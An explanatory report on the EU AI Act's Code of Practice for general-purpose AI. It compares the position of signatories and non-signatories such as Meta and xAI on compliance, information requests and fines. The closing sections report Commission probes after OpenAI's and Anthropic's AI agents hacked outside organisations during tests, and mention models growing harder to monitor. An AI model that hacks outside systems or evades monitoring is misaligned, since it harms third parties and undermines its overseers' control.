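A company that refuses to sign the Code breaks no rule. The AI Act imposes the same duties on signatories and non-signatories, and the Commission has the same powers over both. Signing changes how a company proves that it complies, and perhaps how many questions it gets from the AI Office.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* set out these differences. They are dated 18 July 2025, the day Meta announced its refusal to sign. The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission will base its enforcement on them, so they are the best guide to what a non-signatory can expect.

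### What a company gives up

| | Signatory | Non-signatory |
|---|---|---|
| Duties under the Act | Articles 53 and 55 | Articles 53 and 55 |
| Way of proving compliance | Following the Code | Alternative adequate means |
| Focus of enforcement | Whether the company follows the Code | Whether the company's own measures satisfy the Act |
| Requests for information and for access to models | As the AI Office sees fit | Possibly more |
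| Presumption of conformity | No | No |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million |
| Code commitments as a mitigating factor | Possible | No equivalent in the guidelines |

A company gets the benefits of signing only for the chapters it signs. Meta signed none, so it lacks them for every duty the Code covers. xAI lacks them only for documentation and copyright, the subjects of the two chapters it did not sign.

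The main benefit of signing is that a company knows in advance what the AI Office will check, because the Commission will concentrate on monitoring whether signatories keep to the Code. A non-signatory has to defend both its choice of method and the way it has applied that method.

The European Commission also promises signatories "increased trust", because they will be open about the measures they take. Some critics doubt that the Code makes companies this open. Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that the Code leaves providers to define what is relevant, so a company can meet its requirements while disclosing little. In an open letter summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), three civil society groups warn that the most demanding obligations rest on companies' own declarations, and ask the EU to build the capacity to verify them. If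 these critics are right, the AI Office may understand signatories less well than the guidelines assume, and there is less reason to treat non-signatories with more suspicion.

### Reports and the gap analysis

Neither the Act nor the guidelines list methods that would qualify as "alternative adequate means" of compliance. The European Commission expects a non-signatory to report its measures to the AI Office and to explain how they ensure compliance. It suggests a gap analysis comparing the company's measures with those in the Code.

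For example, the Code sets a two-day deadline for reporting a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. If a non-signatory's own policy allowed five days, the company would record the difference in its gap analysis and argue that five days is still prompt enough for the Act. It would be harder to justify lacking a measure entirely, such as free access for independent evaluators. The company would have to show that it does something equivalent or that the Act doesn't require the measure.

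The guidelines mention the gap analysis only as one way to explain compliance, and they do not treat a gap as a breach. But a company that writes one compares itself with the Code it rejected, and every gap it admits is an obvious subject for further questions. This gives some support to Meta's complaint that the Code adds to the law.

Non-signatories submit their reports through EU SEND, the platform that signatories use for their safety documents, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. The page describes reports on how companies "intend to comply", so a company can presumably file one before all its measures are in place. The July 2025 guidelines set no deadline for these reports.

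Non-signatories may also receive more requests for information and for access to their models, so that the AI Office can run its own evaluations. The European Commission reasons that the Office will know less about how these companies comply and will typically need more detail, including about changes to a model over its lifetime. That could be a lot of work for a company that updates its models often, as Meta does with Muse.

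The Commission says only that non-signatories "may" face more requests, so a non-signatory that reports fully could receive fewer than a signatory that reports badly.

### No presumption of conformity

Only a harmonised standard gives a provider a presumption of conformity, which means that the Commission starts from the position that the provider complies. Martino Lena's description of the Code as a way to create a "presumption of compliance" therefore overstates what signatories get.

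If European standards bodies take too long to produce harmonised standards, or produce unsatisfactory ones, the Commission can adopt its own common specifications. Meta could follow a harmonised standard without signing the Code, and would then have a stronger legal position than signatories have today.

The Commission can also give the Code more force by approving it through an implementing act, a type of binding EU legislation, which would give it "general validity" within the EU. This step is separate from the August 2025 finding of adequacy. The guidelines do not explain what general validity would mean for a company that has refused to sign.

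### The Signatory Taskforce

The AI Office's taskforce for signatories first met on 30 January 2026 and met again on 13 March. Its members include OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, and it coordinates on guidance, technical developments and research (Bertuzzi 2026, *AI model developers see EU launch task force*).

By staying outside, Meta gives up influence over how the AI Office interprets the Code. Members can learn how the Office reads a vague measure and argue for a different reading before it writes guidance. That guidance could later affect Meta too if the Office compares Meta's measures with the Code.

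It is unclear whether xAI belongs to the taskforce. Bertuzzi does not name it as a member but mentions other, unnamed companies that have joined.

### Deadlines and fines

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025. Meta gets this extra time for any Llama model it placed on the EU market before that date, but not for Muse, which it first released in 2026.

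The European Commission does not require a company to retrain the older models or make them "unlearn" data if this is impossible for past actions, if information about the training data is missing, or if retrieving that information would be a disproportionate burden. The company must disclose and justify such cases in its copyright policy and its public summary of training content.

Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to request information, evaluate models, and ask a provider to reduce a risk or recall a model. It can also impose fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

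Meta's revenue in 2025 was roughly $200 billion, so the ceiling for a fine would be about $6 billion:

0.03 × $200 billion = $6 billion

This is a maximum, and a first fine could be far smaller. The €15 million figure matters only for companies with a turnover below €500 million, because 3% of a larger turnover is more than €15 million. It can be severe for those companies, since a developer with a turnover of €50 million could be fined up to 30% of a year's revenue.

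Signing the Code does not lower the maximum fine. If Meta had signed all three chapters, the Commission could still fine it up to about $6 billion for breaking the Act. However, when setting the amount, the Commission may treat commitments that a company has implemented in line with the Code as a mitigating factor. The guidelines do not specify how much this would reduce the fine, and signing without implementing the commitments would not reduce it. xAI could argue for a lower fine in a case about systemic risk, but would have little basis for doing so in one about its copyright policy.

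### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect. Each was titled "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler. The Office also asked providers of models with systemic risk about their duties under Article 55.

Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told Euractiv that developers of some of the most advanced models were among the recipients, but did not name them. She said that the Commission wanted to know:

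- how developers secure their models and infrastructure, so that neither people nor an AI can steal a model
- how much access they give to external evaluators, and what they do with outside safety recommendations
- how they monitor the use of a model after its release

The requests test the Commission's claim that it will ask fewer questions of companies it understands well. Virkkunen said that some providers did not receive the safety request because the Commission had already been in "very close dialogue" with them for months. That fits the reasoning in the guidelines, but she did not say whether those providers had signed the Code, and a non-signatory could also have kept in close contact with the AI Office.

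The Commission sent requests about copyright to more than 30 companies, which it chose based on their conduct. Virkkunen said that it had contacted developers that had not published a summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions about copyright. Signatories could fall into either group. Anthropic and Mistral, for example, had not used the summary template when Maynard checked. xAI published its first summary in July, so a missing summary is unlikely to have been a reason to contact it in August.

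Companies have to provide the information the Commission requests. If a company does not answer, the Commission can send another request, and the company then risks a fine for failing to respond, as Euractiv explains.

There is little evidence of how the AI Office has treated Meta and xAI. Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Mistral did not immediately reply when Euractiv asked whether the Commission had contacted them. Neither Euractiv nor Mätzler names Meta or xAI as a recipient, or mentions a report from either company on its alternative means of compliance.

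Despite this silence, the two companies may have filed something. The European Commission promises to keep information from supervision and investigations confidential, so Meta could have submitted a thorough gap analysis without outsiders knowing. It could also have submitted nothing and be in a dispute with the AI Office that neither side has made public.

A business that builds on Grok or Muse can also complain to the AI Office if it believes the provider has broken the Act, whether or not the provider signed the Code. According to Mätzler, the Office has launched a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for businesses that build on models.

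### Two signatories under scrutiny

The Commission has confirmed that it sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, both signatories. *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported on 14 October that the Commission was investigating the two companies because their AI agents had hacked outside organisations during tests. According to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), both had already provided documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests.

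The Commission later followed up, asking how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices, according to Uuk's summary. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that these could open in December or slip to January. A Commission spokesperson said only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. The Commission has not announced any finding against either company.

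Signing the Code has not protected OpenAI and Anthropic from close scrutiny, and the Commission never promised that it would. It promised to focus on whether signatories follow the Code. The hacking incidents would have been a reason to question any developer, and early cases were likely to involve signatories because most leading Western developers have signed.

Comparing how the Commission treats a signatory and a non-signatory after similar incidents would be a better test, but no such comparison is available yet. If the Commission fines OpenAI or Anthropic, its decision may also give the first indication of how much Code commitments reduce a fine.

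First, the Commission may have to establish that the Act covers the incidents. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research, but legal experts have questioned whether the Act covers that stage, according to Stanciuc.

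The Code does not settle this dispute. OpenAI and Anthropic made detailed promises about risk assessment and security when they signed it, and the AI Office can ask whether they kept them. But breaking a promise in a voluntary code does not in itself breach the Act, so a fine for the incidents would still depend on how far the Act applies to testing.
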